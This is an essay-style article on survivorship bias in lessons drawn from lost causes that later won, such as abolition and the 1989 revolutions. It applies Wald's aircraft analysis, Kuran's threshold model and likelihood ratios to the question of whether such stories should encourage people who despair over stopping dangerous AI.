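# Survivorship bias in lessons drawn from lost causes that later won

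## What survivorship bias is and why it matters for stories of hopeless causes

People who work to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, and who expect to fail, often hear an argument from history. Sensible people once told the opponents of slavery that they could not win, since slavery was legal, profitable and ancient. Sensible people also told the dissidents of communist Eastern Europe that they could not win, since the other side had the police and the army. Both groups won, and the argument is that anyone who despairs over AI should therefore keep trying too.

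Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by only the members that passed some filter, because the others are out of sight. It is the usual objection to drawing lessons from lost causes that later won, where the filter is success. People remember abolition and the revolutions of 1989 because of how they ended, while a movement that fought as long and lost seldom gets a school lesson or a public holiday. Someone who looks only at the famous cases would see victory follow persistence every time, even if 99 out of 100 persistent movements lost.

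In the autumn of 2024, Oren Cass, the chief economist of the think tank American Compass, raised the objection of survivorship bias against a related idea, that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends toward justice. Martin Luther King Jr. made that line famous, and it goes back to the abolitionist preacher Theodore Parker. Cass wrote that the history books record the civil rights movement and the New Deal's protections for workers, while bold ideas that came to nothing are forgotten, so young activists conclude that whatever they take up next will one day be conventional wisdom. Cass was arguing against political opponents, and in his account the forgotten causes lost because they were foolish. The objection holds without that claim, because good causes are forgotten too. This matters for people who despair over AI, because they are usually sure that their cause is good but doubt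 that it will win.

### Diagoras and the painted sailors

The objection is more than two thousand years old. It appears in Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*, which is included in English translation in *Cicero's Tusculan Disputations* (2005). The introduction in Liberty Fund's *Cicero on the Gods* dates his philosophical works to the two years before his death in 43 BC. In book 3 of the dialogue, Cotta, a character who doubts that the gods look after human beings, tells a story about Diagoras, a Greek reputed to be an atheist. On the island of Samothrace, a friend showed Diagoras the many pictures of people who had prayed in a storm at sea and survived, and asked how he could still deny that the gods cared. Diagoras answered that he saw the ones who were saved, and asked where to find the pictures of the ones who drowned.

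The pictures on that wall are accurate. Each of those sailors may well have prayed, and each came home. But the sailors who drowned could not commission pictures, so the wall would look the same whether prayer saved everyone who tried it or made no difference. Diagoras's retort shows that the pictures are not evidence that prayer works, but it does not show that prayer is useless. Likewise, the objection to the stories of abolition and 1989 removes them as evidence but gives no reason to think that lost causes usually stay lost.

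Cotta adds a second story, which people repeat less often. Diagoras was at sea in a storm, and the frightened crew blamed their trouble on having let an atheist aboard. He pointed to the other ships in the same storm and asked whether each of them was also carrying a Diagoras. This time he was asking for a comparison between ships with and without the supposed cause.

To find out what prayer did for sailors, one would have to count everyone who prayed in a storm, including those who drowned. This total number of attempts is the *denominator*. Dividing the number of wins by it gives the *base rate*, the share of all comparable cases that had the outcome in question. The same three stories of victory could come from ten attempts, a base rate of 30%, or from three thousand, a base rate of 0.1%.

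Social scientists call the underlying mistake *selection on the dependent variable*, which means choosing cases to study because they had the outcome one wants to explain. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) discusses this mistake in books about how companies and people get ahead, and illustrates it with a small imaginary population. An author picks five successes, four of which share a feature. Only six of the population's seventeen successes have that feature, and when the failures are included, the feature is associated more with failure than with success. The author has left out the failures and also picked the successes that suit the point. People who tell stories of hopeless causes can be criticized for both. They choose movements that won, and among those they choose the ones that struggled for a long time against bad odds,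 because a quick victory wouldn't comfort anyone in despair.

Lifchits and colleagues also explain when successes alone can teach something. If a feature is more common in a representative sample of successes than in the whole population, then success is more likely with the feature than without it. Someone who knew how common stubborn persistence is among all movements, and who had a representative sample of winners rather than two favourite examples, could tell without studying the losers whether persistent movements win more often.

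### Wald's aircraft, on paper and in legend

The standard modern example of survivorship bias is a wartime problem about aeroplanes. During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald joined the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University and wrote eight memoranda on aircraft damage, which the Center for Naval Analyses published as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). The memoranda address how to estimate the danger of a hit when investigators could inspect only the planes that returned.

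In the simplest version every hit leaves the plane flying with the same probability, *q*, and only enemy fire brings planes down. A plane that takes two hits then returns with probability *q*², and a plane that takes three with probability *q*³. Suppose that a share *a*₂ of all the planes sent out came back with exactly two holes. The share that took two hits, lost planes included, must have been *a*₂ divided by *q*². Wald rebuilds the shares for one hit, two hits, three hits and so on in this way. Together they have to equal the share of planes that took any hit at all, which is everything except *a*₀, the share that came back untouched:

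$$\frac{a_1}{q}+\frac{a_2}{q^2}+\frac{a_3}{q^3}+\cdots = 1-a_0$$

An air force can count everything in this equation except *q*, so it can solve for *q*. In an example with invented figures, 400 planes leave, 359 return, and 240 of those have no damage. The equation gives a *q* of 0.85, so a hit brings down a plane 15% of the time.

Wald then asks where the hits landed. He assumes that enemy fire hits each part of the plane in proportion to its area, and compares that with the holes on the planes that returned. If a part has fewer holes than expected for its area, hits there tend to be fatal. The chance of surviving a hit there is the part's share of the holes divided by its share of the area, multiplied by 0.85.

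| Part of the plane | Share of the area | Share of the holes on returning planes | Chance that a hit brings the plane down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

The fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines, and a hit on the engines is about eight times as likely to bring the plane down.

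In the popular version, officers want to put armour on the fuselage, where they see the most holes, and Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there do not come back. Bill Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the most dramatic parts of this story. Apart from the memoranda, he found only two vague passages in a memoir by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis, neither of which names Wald. Casselman added that Wald offers no advice on what the military should do. That is slightly too strong, because the last memorandum ends by remarking that such results can serve as guides for placing protective armour. Casselman withdrew part of his complaint in a postscript, after a reader pointed him to another note by Wallis, which recalls that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes, and that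 Wald reasoned from the assumption that hits fell evenly. The core of the legend therefore depends on a colleague's recollection, published in 1980, and there is no evidence for the scene in which Wald corrects the officers.

The famous picture of a plane covered in red dots is even more recent. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced it to Cameron Moll, a speaker at web conferences, who in about 2005 put made-up dots on the outline of an aircraft he had picked at random. Analysts did go on to apply Wald's method to data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. His memoranda were nearly lost. According to Casselman, Wallis found a box of old papers around 1980, and the colleague who went through it kept Wald's and judged most of the rest not worth saving.

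Wald's work is useful for studying lost causes because it shows what information he needed besides the damage on the returning planes. He knew how many planes had set out, but he also needed an outside estimate of where hits fall, from the spread of the enemy's guns or from test firing. Wald shows why the returning planes cannot supply this estimate. Suppose a plane has two areas and all the holes on the returning planes are in one of them. The enemy may never hit the other area, or every hit there may be fatal, and the returning planes can't show which. Similarly, if all the famous winning movements persisted, persistence may be what separates winners from losers, or nearly all movements, losers included, may persist. We also have no equivalent of Wald's count of planes, because nobody kept a register of people who set out to change the world.

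### The two examples and the cause they are supposed to encourage

The two stock examples are the abolition of slavery and Charter 77. A committee to abolish the slave trade formed in London in 1787. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 and passed the act that ended slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, forty-six years after the committee first met. In the United States, slavery lasted until 1865 and ended only after a civil war. Charter 77 was a declaration that a few hundred Czechoslovak citizens issued in January 1977, asking their government to keep its promises to respect human rights. The government harassed and imprisoned signatories for years. In 1989 the communist governments of Central and Eastern Europe fell, including Czechoslovakia's.

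Both count as *lost causes* in this report, meaning causes that informed people of the time, often including supporters, judged very unlikely to succeed. (The Southern myth about the American Civil War called the Lost Cause is a separate subject.) The judgement has to predate the outcome. A victor's memoirs are a poor guide because worse odds make a victory look greater. A *persistent movement* is an organised effort that people keep up for years against poor prospects, whether or not it succeeds.

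AI safety work aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe. Researchers study what goes on inside these systems and how to make them behave as intended, and campaigners press for laws, treaties and restraint by AI companies. Some of these people expect to fail. They think that companies are making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it, that any company that slows down will lose ground to its competitors, and that nobody may be able to correct a serious mistake with a system more capable than its makers. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally for any superhuman AI built with methods like today's, and they call for an international halt. A reader who believes them and doubts that governments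 will agree to a halt has reached the kind of hopelessness that the stories of abolition and 1989 are supposed to relieve.

Whether the treatment is sound depends on which of three questions the stories answer, and the usual telling runs them together.

A single victory is an *existence proof*. It shows that a seemingly hopeless cause can win, even if someone chose the case because the cause won, but it doesn't show how often such causes win. Few people who despair over AI put the chance of success at exactly zero, so proof that the chance is above zero changes their views very little.

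How often do such causes win? Here the denominator is indispensable, and here survivorship bias does its damage.

Whether to work for a cause depends on its odds of winning, but also on the stakes, how much one more person adds, and what else that person could be doing. Someone might reasonably devote a career to a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing a catastrophe, or decline to join a cause that will probably win without them. People giving pep talks tend to slide from "it has happened" to "it is not so unlikely" to "so carry on", but each step needs its own argument.

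People mostly disagree about which of these questions the examples address. Some think the victories are evidence of better odds, because informed people called a cause hopeless when it was not. Others think we can learn almost nothing about the odds from the victories, since the same stories would be told however many other movements had failed, and the losers, as the historian E. P. Thompson complained, are forgotten. Still others, in the spirit of Václav Havel, the playwright who helped found Charter 77 and refused to treat hope as a forecast, think the purpose of the examples was always to show, whatever the odds, how people can act well when they do not expect to win.

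## The view that the examples are evidence of better odds

In *Hope in the Dark*, the American writer Rebecca Solnit (2004) drew largely on past victories to try to talk opponents of the Iraq war out of despair soon after they had failed to stop it. In her 2015 foreword, she described a victory as "evidence that sometimes we win", and wrote that people who know this history can be confident of changing the world because they have changed it many times before. As one example, she noted that in 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall fell, almost nobody expected the Soviet bloc to break up, although people had been organizing against it since the 1970s. She compared such movements to a fungus that spreads underground until rain brings up the mushrooms.

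Solnit also has an answer to survivorship bias, although she doesn't use the term. She thinks activists remember defeats and forget wins, whereas the usual objection is that people do the opposite. Radicals campaigned for decades against Indonesia's occupation of East Timor, but the subject dropped out of the news once the country was free. Campaigners fought for years against coal mining on Hopi and Navajo land at Black Mesa, and people stopped talking about that too after the mines shut in 2005. If she is right, the list of remembered victories is too short. But both kinds of forgetting can happen at once. Activists may overlook wins that have become part of ordinary life, while nobody remembers a movement that broke up without achieving anything. Solnit grants that major movements have failed, but she doesn't count them, so we can't tell from her book whether more wins or more defeats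 have been forgotten.

Shortly before the 2021 United Nations climate conference, The New Republic gave climate campaigners a blunter lesson, "Don't give up." It borrowed an example from the activist and scholar Angela Davis. In 1850 American abolitionists saw Congress pass the Fugitive Slave Act, which made the federal government help catch people who had escaped slavery. Most of them lived to see the Thirteenth Amendment end slavery in 1865. Jeanne Theoharis, a biographer of Rosa Parks, told the magazine that when Parks was organizing in the 1950s, nothing suggested that she would live to see any change. In 1955 a jury acquitted the men responsible for the death of Emmett Till, a Black fourteen-year-old. Alabama later executed Jeremiah Reeves, a young Black man whom Parks and others had spent years trying to save. Congress then passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965 and the Fair Housing Act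 in 1968. Theoharis concluded that the present looks bleak too, but that "we could be on the cusp of change".

Campaigners who want governments to halt the development of advanced AI use the same kind of example. PauseAI, a campaign group that started in 2023, cites the abolition of slavery on its web page *The Feasibility of a Pause* as a victory over strong short-term economic incentives. The page also lists arms control and environmental treaties as evidence that governments could agree to a pause. Holly Elmore, who organizes a separate group called PauseAI US, compares a pause with civil rights and gay marriage in her June 2026 essay *Overton window shift amnesia* (the Overton window is the range of opinions that people regard as acceptable at a given time). She expects that pausing AI "will very likely feel impossible until it feels inevitable". She remembers that almost none of the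 older people around her supported gay marriage in 2000, and finds that most such people have since forgotten that they objected.

### Claims that one victory can refute

Abolition shows that a campaign can beat an industry with a great deal of money at stake, and the treaties PauseAI cites show that governments sometimes agree to give up a technology. Some people deny both. Under the Montreal Protocol, 197 countries banned the production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and PauseAI says emissions of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99% since 1986. It also says that 60 countries have banned human cloning wholly or in part, without a binding treaty, and that nobody has verified a case of a cloned human.

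A pessimist can still argue more narrowly that governments may be able to give up refrigerant gases, but not a technology that they expect to decide both economic growth and military power. None of these examples covers that claim. PauseAI answers people who find no precedent by saying that everything that ever happened had a first time. The lack of a precedent doesn't prove a pause impossible, but PauseAI's answer isn't a reason to think one likely, because it applies equally to plans that will fail.

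### Why almost nobody foresaw 1989

A better reason to doubt despair is that the people who took part were surprised by their success. When the Czechoslovak authorities arrested Václav Havel in October 1989, he did not know whether they would hold him for two days or two years. On 10 December a friend nominated him for president, and Havel thought it out of the question that a parliament left over from the old regime would elect him. It elected him unanimously nineteen days later. Havel told this story to the US Congress in February 1990, in a speech that the blog post *The Soviet Union’s flag came down for the last time today 1991* reprints.

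The economist Timur Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), published some months before the Berlin Wall fell, collected similar misjudgements from earlier revolutions. At the start of 1917 Lenin, in exile in Switzerland, said in a talk that the revolution in Russia would come too late for men of his age to see it. The Tsar fell within weeks. Three days before he fell, the British ambassador reported to London, "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious." In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, sixteen months before the revolution drove him out. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led that revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest.

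These people had excellent information and a lot to lose by being wrong. If they could not judge their own chances accurately, someone who works on AI safety and feels the cause is hopeless may be misjudging its chances too.

Kuran's explanation is that people who dislike their government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. He calls this *preference falsification*. In the 1989 paper each person has a private preference, *x*, which runs from 0 for someone who fully supports the government to 1 for someone who fully supports the opposition. In public, a person has to side with one or the other. Two things matter to that choice: how other people will treat them, and how much it bothers them to be dishonest. A person sides with the opposition when

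$$F(S)+N(x) > f(1-S)+N(1-x)$$

Here *S* is the share of people they expect to support the opposition. *F* is the social reward for siding with the opposition, and *f* is the reward for siding with the government. Each reward grows with the size of the side. *N* is the satisfaction of taking a public stand close to one's real opinion. As *S* rises, the left side of the inequality grows and the first term on the right shrinks, so people who dislike the government less strongly begin to switch. A person's *threshold* is the level of *S* at which they switch. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had earlier used thresholds to explain riots. He used the term "instigators" for people who will riot even when nobody else does.

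In Kuran's model, each person has so little influence that they take the outcome as given. They decide whether to join the opposition based only on how many others would be with them and the strain of lying about their views.

In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) applied this theory to Eastern Europe. He argued that East Europeans hid what they thought of their communist governments and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chance of a successful uprising. He illustrated this with a society of ten people, and a version of his example shows how small a decisive change can be.

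In country A, Anna will protest even if nobody else does. Ben and Clara will each join once they see two other people protesting. Six more people need to see three, four, five, six, seven and eight protesters respectively, and one person will never join. On an ordinary day Anna protests alone, because nobody is willing to be the second protester. Then a government official treats Ben so badly that he becomes willing to join a single protester. He joins Anna, and Clara joins once she sees the two of them. The next person joins when there are three protesters, and so on, until nine of the ten are on the street.

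Country B is the same except that Clara needs to see three protesters instead of two. There, Ben joins Anna after the same insult from the official, but nobody follows them.

| | How many others each person must see protesting | Protesters in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, before the insult | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 1 |
| Country A, after the insult | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 9 |
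| Country B, before the insult | 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 1 |
| Country B, after the insult | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 2 |

Before the insult, a visitor to either country would see one protester. Nobody can observe the thresholds, not even a secret policeman or a dissident, so progress can stay invisible until the end. Suppose that dissidents in country B spend ten years passing around banned essays, and the only effect is that Clara now needs two companions instead of three. Country B has turned into country A, but the street looks the same. Solnit's fungus is a metaphor for this kind of change, and Kuran's model explains how it could happen.

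### What the model offers a campaign to pause AI

The model also supports an argument that PauseAI makes. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), call the claim that a pause is impossible a self-fulfilling belief, since people who are sure that nobody can stop the race don't try to. Something similar is true in both of the ten-person countries, where people stay at home because they expect everyone else to. Even before the insult, a protest of nine would be as stable as a protest of one, because each of the nine would see eight others out and none of them would want to go home.

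Organizers can sometimes get around this. In country B, Ben's change of heart was not enough, but Ben, Clara and the next most willing person could agree to join Anna at the same moment. Each of the three would then see three others, which is enough for them, and the rest would follow. Kuran made the point about pressure groups. *The Soviet Union’s flag came down for the last time today 1991* quotes his article as saying that where a small group fails to start a bandwagon, "a slightly better organized or a slightly larger one might". Da Rui and Fournes apply the same idea when they ask for money to build a movement before a crisis. They argue that a sudden event can bring a surge of public support, but only an existing movement can use it.

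Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, behaved like someone with a threshold when she agreed with PauseAI at the group's conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. If enough members are like her, a parliament could change its position quickly once voters began to press them.

The comparison with 1989 is weaker when it comes to the public. The revolutions Kuran describes were surprising because people had hidden what they wanted, and people in democracies have little reason to hide their opinion of AI. PauseAI itself cites polls in which almost 70% of respondents support a pause, while Da Rui and Fournes say that the largest AI safety protest so far, in London, drew 300 people. Clearly, many people who support a pause haven't acted on it, but the polls already show their support. We don't know how much they would do for a pause, or under what circumstances. They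 might do a great deal, or most of them might never do anything beyond answering a poll.

### The quiet countries that stay quiet

Kuran's model explains why most attempts go nowhere just as well as it explains how a hopeless cause can suddenly win. Solnit gives the example of Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian street seller who set himself on fire in December 2010 after police harassment. His death set off a revolution in Tunisia and then uprisings across the Arab world. Kuran used the same example in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*. He said that Bouazizi was not the first person to burn himself in protest, and that tens of other cases had not led to a revolution.

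He said much the same about Iran. Historians explain its revolution by the gap between rich and poor and by the Shah's repression of practising Muslims, but many other countries had both and had no revolution. Kuran also described what happens when a bandwagon stops early. One person speaks out and two more follow, but no fourth joins them, and the regime tortures or kills all three. Mounk added that there is surely a lot of discontent in North Korea today, but there has been no revolution.

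In the 1989 paper, Kuran openly chose his cases by their outcome, studying only revolutions that nobody had anticipated. He compared himself to a medical researcher who asks why seemingly healthy people sometimes drop dead of a heart attack. This is a sensible way to study how unexpected revolutions happen, but it can't show how likely a quiet dictatorship is to fall.

Suppose that 100 countries each have a lone protester, and that 5 are like country A and 95 are like country B. The same insult happens in all of them, and 5 governments fall. Someone who can't tell which kind of country they live in should put the chance of revolution at 5%. Learning this should make a dissident more hopeful if they had been certain of failure, and much less hopeful if they had expected even odds.

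If our impressions of a cause are unreliable, we should rely less on them and more on the base rate. The main weakness in the argument from surprise is that this raises the estimated odds only for people whose estimate was below the base rate, and finding the base rate requires counting the causes that failed too.

### Every winner was once hopeless

Campaigners whose cause is called hopeless often point out that informed observers said the same about abolition, civil rights and the fall of communism before those causes won. If informed people judged 1,000 causes hopeless and 20 of them went on to win, anyone who studied those 20 would find that informed people had written off every one. A cause judged hopeless would still have a 2% chance of winning.

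The stories show that every winning cause in this example once looked hopeless. A person in despair wants to know how often hopeless-looking causes win, which here is one time in fifty. The Fugitive Slave Act shows that a movement can suffer a terrible defeat fifteen years before it wins, but movements that never win suffer terrible defeats too.

The experts' surprise doesn't show that they were wrong, either. If they had given each of the 1,000 causes a 2% chance, they would have been exactly right about the whole group, and the 20 successes that people write books about would still have astonished them. Lenin's remark in Switzerland was a bad forecast if he meant that the revolution could not come soon, but if he meant only that it was very unlikely, one revolution can't show that he was mistaken.

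To find out whether a feeling of hopelessness is a weak signal, we also need to look at causes that experts thought promising. If 400 out of 1,000 promising causes won, against 20 out of 1,000 hopeless ones, the experts were telling the two groups apart very well, and anyone whose cause they call hopeless should take that seriously. If only 20 out of 1,000 promising causes won, the experts' judgement was no better than chance. The stories of surprising victories would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which is true.

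Elmore and Kuran both make points about memory that seem to help the hopeful side, because they suggest that we underestimate how bleak the winning causes once looked. Elmore says that people forget how strongly they once resisted a change, so past victories come to look inevitable. Kuran says that people who join a revolution late claim afterwards that they had opposed the old regime all along. But in the example of the 1,000 causes, every winner already looked as bleak as possible, and the chance of winning is still 2%.

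### A reason to be less certain

Forecasts recorded in advance and later checked, whether or not they came true, would be much better evidence. Elmore comes closest to offering this for AI. She recalls that when she began organizing, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was all but impossible and that the risk of human extinction was too weird a subject for a mass movement. About three years later, she writes, Americans ranked AI danger as more important than abortion or guns, and former presidential candidate Mitt Romney called the extinction risk "our highest and most urgent national priority". If her account is right, the experts badly misjudged how quickly the public and some politicians would take up the subject.

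Unlike the abolition of slavery, this is evidence about the cause in question, and people who are sure that politics around AI can't change should take it into account. But Elmore relies on her own memory of what other people said, and her essay is about how badly people remember such things, although she believes her memory is better than most. She also chose forecasts that failed. The most important forecast, that governments will not agree to an international pause, has not failed so far, and Elmore herself writes that a treaty is still a long way off.

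The remaining argument for better odds is that people should be less certain of their estimates. Suppose someone puts the chance of an effective pause at one in a thousand, mainly because the cause feels hopeless. After reading Kuran, they might decide they can't really distinguish between one in a thousand, one in a hundred and one in ten. Giving the three equal weight raises their estimate to about 3.7%. That is 37 times as high as before and could well change what they decide to do with their career, though they would still expect to fail about 96 times out of 100. The same arguments would give someone who started at 30% no reason to raise their estimate.

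PauseAI's appeal does not depend on a pause being likely. At the end of its page, the group asks people who think a pause is quite improbable to join anyway if they believe in the biggest risks and have no better strategy.

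## The view that the examples say almost nothing about the odds

Sceptics accept that hopeless-looking causes sometimes win, but they argue that a speaker could tell the same few stories whether such causes win often or hardly ever. Listeners therefore learn almost nothing about the odds. Historians complained about this use of the past long before anyone worried about AI, although they were defending the losers rather than estimating the odds.

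E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) covers 1780 to 1832, when machines and factories were changing how English people worked. In the preface, Thompson objects to histories that search this period for forerunners of the welfare state, socialism or sensible labour relations. He calls this the "Pilgrim's Progress" orthodoxy, after John Bunyan's story of a Christian who travels to heaven. Such historians remember only the people whose hopes matched what happened later, while "the blind alleys, the lost causes, and the losers themselves are forgotten".

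The losers Thompson wanted to rescue from "the enormous condescension of posterity" included weavers who kept working hand looms as their trade died, cloth finishers who joined the machine-breaking Luddites, and followers of the prophet Joanna Southcott. The radicals of the time could be as stubborn as the abolitionists. The publisher Richard Carlile and his shop assistants together spent more than 200 years in prison for offences like publishing Thomas Paine.

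Thompson uses "successful" to mean that people's aspirations anticipated later developments, which is different from getting what they campaigned for. American temperance campaigners worked for most of a century to ban alcohol, and won a constitutional amendment in 1919. The country repealed it in 1933, and nobody now cites temperance to encourage despairing activists. So people also forget some victories they no longer agree with.

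Thompson adds that causes that lost in England might still win in Asia or Africa. This makes failures hard to count, because a movement that has lost so far may win later, and the count depends on when one stops waiting.

Herbert Butterfield (1931), in *The Whig Interpretation of History*, had already made a broader complaint. He used the name of the Whigs, a British political party, for histories in which Protestants and Whigs push the world towards modern liberty while Catholics and Tories hold it back. A historian who writes this way starts from the liberty he enjoys, looks back for people who seem to share his ideas, and finds Martin Luther and then a long succession of Whigs. If he isn't careful, he forgets that he drew this line himself and mistakes it for a chain of causes. Once he has decided that Luther was fighting for the future, he can find a hundred quotations to prove it. Butterfield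 called the result "a gigantic optical illusion". He thought the supposed lessons of such histories were "inferences from the particular organization that we have given to our knowledge".

Adding the losing movements to the list would not solve this problem, because people could still describe each winner's history as steady progress. To someone looking back from 1833, the British campaign against slavery seems like forty-six years of persistence that gradually succeeded. Butterfield thought that detailed research usually reveals a messier history, in which progress goes astray and may return "by a back-door", and the result is often one that neither side wanted. If he is right, even someone with a complete list of movements would struggle to say which won.

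Butterfield overstated his case when he called the Whig habit the sum of all errors of historical inference. Jardine (2003) notes that mainstream historians, and Butterfield himself in his later work, resisted using the word so widely. But Butterfield's narrower point, that people select the past to fit the present and then treat the selection as a discovery, doesn't depend on the wider claim.

Cass makes a similar point about the line that the moral arc bends toward justice, which Barack Obama had woven into a rug for the Oval Office. In *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, Magnus Vinding describes two reformers as confident as the abolitionist who coined that line. Lewis Gompertz, an early advocate for animals, wrote in 1824 that the evils of life would be put right over time. In 1906 J. Howard Moore predicted that his views on animals would one day "represent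 Public Opinion and Law". Factory farming came later, and people now exploit and kill animals on a far larger scale than either man knew.

Vinding chose these examples because things turned out badly, so they can't show how often reformers are disappointed, but they are evidence that even a reformer's sincere confidence doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

### How a cause becomes an inspiring story

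A speaker can use a cause to encourage AI safety researchers today only if people attempted it and organized around it, somebody recorded what they did, and the public remembered it. The speaker must also choose it over everything else the public remembers. Causes drop out at each step.

Most people who object to something never try to change it, and most of those who try never build an organization. People are more likely to join a cause that seems to have some chance, so organized movements probably win more often than causes in general. This difference doesn't mislead people in AI safety, because their cause already has organizations, money and staff, and they can reasonably compare it with other organized movements. Someone with a new idea and no supporters should also count the attempts that never became organized movements.

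The later steps are a bigger problem, because whether a cause gets through them depends on whether it won. A victorious movement acquires archives and biographers, while a defeated one may leave little except what its enemies wrote. According to SuperSummary's guide to *The Making of the English Working Class*, Thompson pointed out that most surviving sources on English revolutionaries of the period are Home Office records, including reports from government spies. The government prevented a revolution, and historians then concluded that the threat had been exaggerated.

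People also keep quiet about their own failures. Eskreis-Winkler (2020) argues that failures are common but hidden from the public, partly because people don't realize that a failure contains useful information. YouTube had about 25 million videos about success and 10.9 million about failure, though this is a crude measure because it depends on which words people use. *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the public underestimates failure. It compared what people believed with what had happened in more than 30 areas of life. The public knows about only a third of the species that go extinct, and thinks airport security misses one weapon for every five it actually misses. The paper attributes the gap to underreporting of failure. Political campaigns may differ from airport security, but people who have just dissolved a campaign have little reason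 to publicize it.

Supporters may stop talking about a cause while they remain prominent, so there is no dramatic defeat for anyone to remember. Cass gives the example of Kamala Harris. In October 2024, Fox News asked her about her earlier support for giving undocumented immigrants driver's licences, college tuition and free health care, and she answered, "Listen, that was five years ago."

Finally, the speaker chooses the example. In *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists* (2025), Elmore imagines an online argument in 1858 between an abolitionist and someone who won't oppose a slaveholding uncle. ("EAs" are effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good.) Her readers know that the Civil War began three years later and that slavery ended in 1865, which nobody arguing about slavery in 1858 knew.

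Speakers have so many victories to choose from that they can support almost any strategy. *Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by James Özden of the research group Social Change Lab, gives examples from the American civil rights movement. Activists who favour disruption cite the Freedom Riders, who defied segregation on buses. Those who favour patient organizing cite Ella Baker and the NAACP, and those who favour lobbying cite the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights, which helped pass the Civil Rights Acts of 1960 and 1964. People can therefore draw at least three rival lessons from a single victory. Özden adds that advocates seldom mention the times when their preferred strategy failed, such as democracy protests that ended with a more authoritarian government.

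The table follows 2,000 organized, persistent movements through the last three steps. All the numbers are invented.

| | Winners | Losers | Share that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent movements | 20 | 1,980 | 1% |
| Those with good records | 20 | 990 | 2% |
| Those the public remembers | 15 | 30 | 33% |
| Those the speaker mentions | 5 | 0 | 100% |

The speaker's choice alone would be enough to make the examples uninformative about the odds. Even if every school taught all 2,000 movements, someone looking for encouraging stories would pick five of the winners. So Solnit's argument that activists forget their victories doesn't make the examples more informative. She may be right that the public ought to remember all 20 winners, but the speaker needs only five and would give the same speech.

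### What five victories can tell a listener

Suppose again that there have been 2,000 persistent movements, and a speaker tells an audience about five that won. A listener wonders whether such movements win 1% or 20% of the time. About 20 movements won if the rate is 1%, and about 400 if it is 20%, so the speaker can easily find five either way.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If the ratio is close to 1, the evidence hardly matters. Here the evidence is that the speaker told five true stories of victory. Assume that the speaker will do this whenever at least five movements have won, and that each movement wins with probability *p*, regardless of how the others do. The chance that there are at least five winners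 is then 100% minus the chances of exactly zero, one, two, three or four:

$$P(\text{at least five winners})=1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{2000}{k}p^k(1-p)^{2000-k}$$

This comes to about 99.998% if the win rate is 1%, and is even closer to 100% if the win rate is 20%. The likelihood ratio is therefore

$$\frac{P(\text{five stories}\mid 20\%)}{P(\text{five stories}\mid 1\%)}\approx\frac{1}{0.99998}\approx 1.00002$$

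A listener who considered the two rates equally likely before hearing the five stories would have given a persistent movement a 10.5% chance of winning, and should give it the same chance afterward.

It would be very different if someone had put the names of all 2,000 movements in a hat and drawn five without looking, and all five had won. The chance of that is one in 10 billion if the win rate is 1%, and one in 3,125 if it is 20%. The ratio is now

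$$\frac{0.2^5}{0.01^5}=20^5=3{,}200{,}000$$

and the listener should be practically certain that the rate is 20% rather than 1%. The speaker could tell exactly the same five stories in both cases. What matters is whether the speaker would have told different stories if more movements had lost.

Personal experience can fall between these extremes. A person who joined five struggling movements when young, and saw all five win, chose them before knowing how they would end. Their record is therefore better evidence of the odds than a speech about famous victories, although they may have been good at picking promising causes.

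The stories do rule out some win rates. The next table gives the chance that at least five of the 2,000 movements won, for a range of win rates.

| Win rate | Expected number of winners | Chance of at least five winners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.0002% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 5% |
| 0.2% | 4 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 97% |
| 1% | 20 | 99.998% |
| 20% | 400 | almost 100% |

If persistent movements won only once in 10,000 attempts, the speaker would almost certainly not have found five winners. The stories are strong evidence against a rate that low, and fairly good evidence against one in a thousand. So they show a little more than that winning is possible. But they can't help anyone tell whether the rate is 1% or 20%, and many career decisions depend on that difference.

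All of this depends on the invented figure of 2,000 movements. If there have been 200,000, a win rate of 0.01% would also produce about 20 winners, and the stories would no longer be evidence against that rate. If there have been only 50, five winners would be strong evidence for a higher win rate. The chance of at least five would be about 0.015% at a win rate of 1% and about 98% at 20%, a likelihood ratio of about 6,700 in favor of the higher rate.

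A defender of the examples could therefore argue that very few movements have faced an opponent as rich and established as abolition did, which would make each victory more informative. But the speaker would then also have to leave out any victory over a weaker opponent, and might have fewer than five examples left.

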